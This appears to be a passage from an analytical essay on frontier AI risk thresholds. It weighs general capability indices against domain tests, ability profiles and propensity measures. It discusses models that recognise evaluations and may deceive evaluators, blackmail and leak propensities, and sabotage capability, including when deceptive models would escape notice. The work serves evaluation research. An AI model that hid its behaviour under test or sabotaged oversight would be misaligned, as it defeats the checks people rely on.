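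Anthropic used general capability to trigger extra reporting when its judgments about a specific domain became less reliable. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore committed to a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

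The best argument for a separate test for every threshold is that a domain test can show why a model falls short. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used expert red teaming, in which specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model. It also ran a 16-hour exercise that paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models, and a biological design task with results from 57 people for comparison. Anthropic concluded that the model could recombine published knowledge but could not replace scarce weapons experts, because its original ideas were weak and its strategic judgment was poor. A general score would not have revealed this combination of strengths and weaknesses.

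However, separate tests take a lot of resources, and outside testers have little time. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and based its assessment mostly on information from Anthropic. Running more tests also creates more chances for noise, refusals or an unsuitable format to produce a wrong result.

A trigger is reasonable for small models and minor updates, provided that nobody has trained them in a dangerous area. Frontier models need separate tests, because prediction errors are largest for them and an undetected capability would do the most harm. An index alone is hard to justify even for hazardous knowledge. That knowledge follows general capability more closely than anything else in the safety data, but O'Brien and colleagues showed that developers can change it without changing general ability.

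### Situational awareness as an early sign

Raman and colleagues propose replacing one domain test with another, using situational awareness as an early sign of deception. If a model must be aware of its evaluators to deceive them, a low score that reflects its real ability would be reassuring about this kind of deception, but a high score would not show that the model deceives.

Nayan and colleagues' scores make it possible to estimate where real models fall relative to the proposed limit of 60% accuracy in telling tests from real use. If a model's ratings of tests and of real use follow normal curves of equal width, and half the examples are tests, its best possible accuracy is

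accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2).

Gemma 2 9B's AUROC of 0.676 on chat transcripts corresponds to 63% accuracy, and its AUROC of 0.508 on the format-controlled prompts corresponds to 51%. The same small model would be over the limit on the first test and near chance on the second. The best model on the controlled prompts would reach only 59%.

A fixed limit is therefore hard to use until testers agree on a measure that does not reward models for recognizing a test's format. It may also come too late to serve as an early warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. For current frontier models, measuring evaluation awareness is probably more useful as a check on how far to trust other tests.

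### Ability profiles

A profile of several abilities is an alternative both to one index and to a separate test for every danger. Lexin Zhou and colleagues developed a method for building such profiles, ADeLe, in 2025. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and modelling other people's minds. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question's level of each demand, starting at 0 for none. A tested model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which its chance of success falls to one half. A separate program then uses the ratings to predict whether the model will succeed on new questions.

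An evaluator could rate a dangerous task in the same way and compare its demands with a model's profile. Suppose that troubleshooting a dangerous laboratory procedure requires level 4 scientific knowledge and level 4 judgment about one's own uncertainty. One model has levels 6 and 2, and another has 4 and 4. Both average 4, so an index would give them the same score, but the first would probably fail. Mythos 5.1 resembles the first model in Anthropic's account, which describes it as having a good command of the literature but poor calibration.

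The profile would help most where evaluators cannot safely run the real task. But its 18 scales may not measure 18 separate abilities. If models' levels on all the scales rise together, most of the profile repeats one general score. Researchers would need to show that differences between the scales persist on new questions in other formats. Ratings of single questions also miss some of what matters in long agentic tasks, such as noticing and repairing mistakes. A profile of abilities also does not show what a model tends to do.

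### Thresholds on tendencies

A general score is a particularly poor guide to propensities. Among the 40 models in Wang and colleagues' study, capability correlated at only −0.16 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. At that correlation, the formula gives a typical prediction error of √(1 − 0.16²) = 0.99 standard deviations, so the index adds almost nothing to the prediction. If a model's predicted rate of misconduct is one standard deviation below a limit, the chance that its true rate is above the limit is 15.5%. The chance is 15.9% for a model about which nothing is known, when the limit is one standard deviation above average.

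Capability still matters because it affects how much damage a badly behaved model could do. Anthropic's sabotage threshold reflects this, since it depends on what a system could do *if* someone directed it towards sabotage. Anthropic expects safety arguments for such systems to rely at first on their limited capabilities, but to also need evidence, as models improve, that they lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Google DeepMind similarly accepts a model that has reached its stealth and situational awareness level if security is adequate and the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

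A model's propensity for bad behaviour is hard to measure when that behaviour is rare. If a model behaves well in all of n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour is about 3/n. After 1,000 such tests, the rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluators can look for a capability by pushing the model to do its best, but to measure a propensity they need a great many situations that resemble real use.

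### Whether a general factor would leave fewer warnings

If dangerous capabilities all depend on one general factor, there may be fewer visible failures before a serious one. Suppose that severe harm requires both skill at deception and agentic competence, and that 20% of models exceed the dangerous level of each. If the two abilities are independent, 4% of models exceed both levels and 32% exceed exactly one. Models in the second group might alert people by failing visibly, either because they cannot finish long tasks or because their deception is caught. If the abilities correlate at 0.79, about 13% of models exceed both levels and 15% exceed only one, and if they correlate perfectly, 20% exceed both and none exceed only one.

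There is also a good argument that a general factor would give *more* warning, because developers can follow a general index for years and estimate when it will reach a dangerous level. If the capacities are distinct, a change in training could raise one of them while the index hardly moves. OpenAI's cyber announcement shows how suddenly developers can discover this. OpenAI based it on evaluations from "the past few days" and had reached its conclusion the night before. Yet in Lee's figures, the released version was only slightly ahead of its predecessor on the general index.

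An index of general capability can jump too. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over its previous frontier model on many benchmarks. After later models, Anthropic concluded that the trend had moved up once and then continued at about its old rate. If one factor drives every dangerous capability, such a jump raises them all together.

A strong general factor makes the average trend easier to forecast, but it removes the models with uneven skills whose failures might have warned people of what was coming. Developers can partly make up for this lost warning by scoring progress within a task. For a 50-step cyberattack, for example, they could record how many steps a model completes before it needs help. That number would rise well before the model could complete the whole attack, whether the improvement came from general capability or from cyber skill alone.
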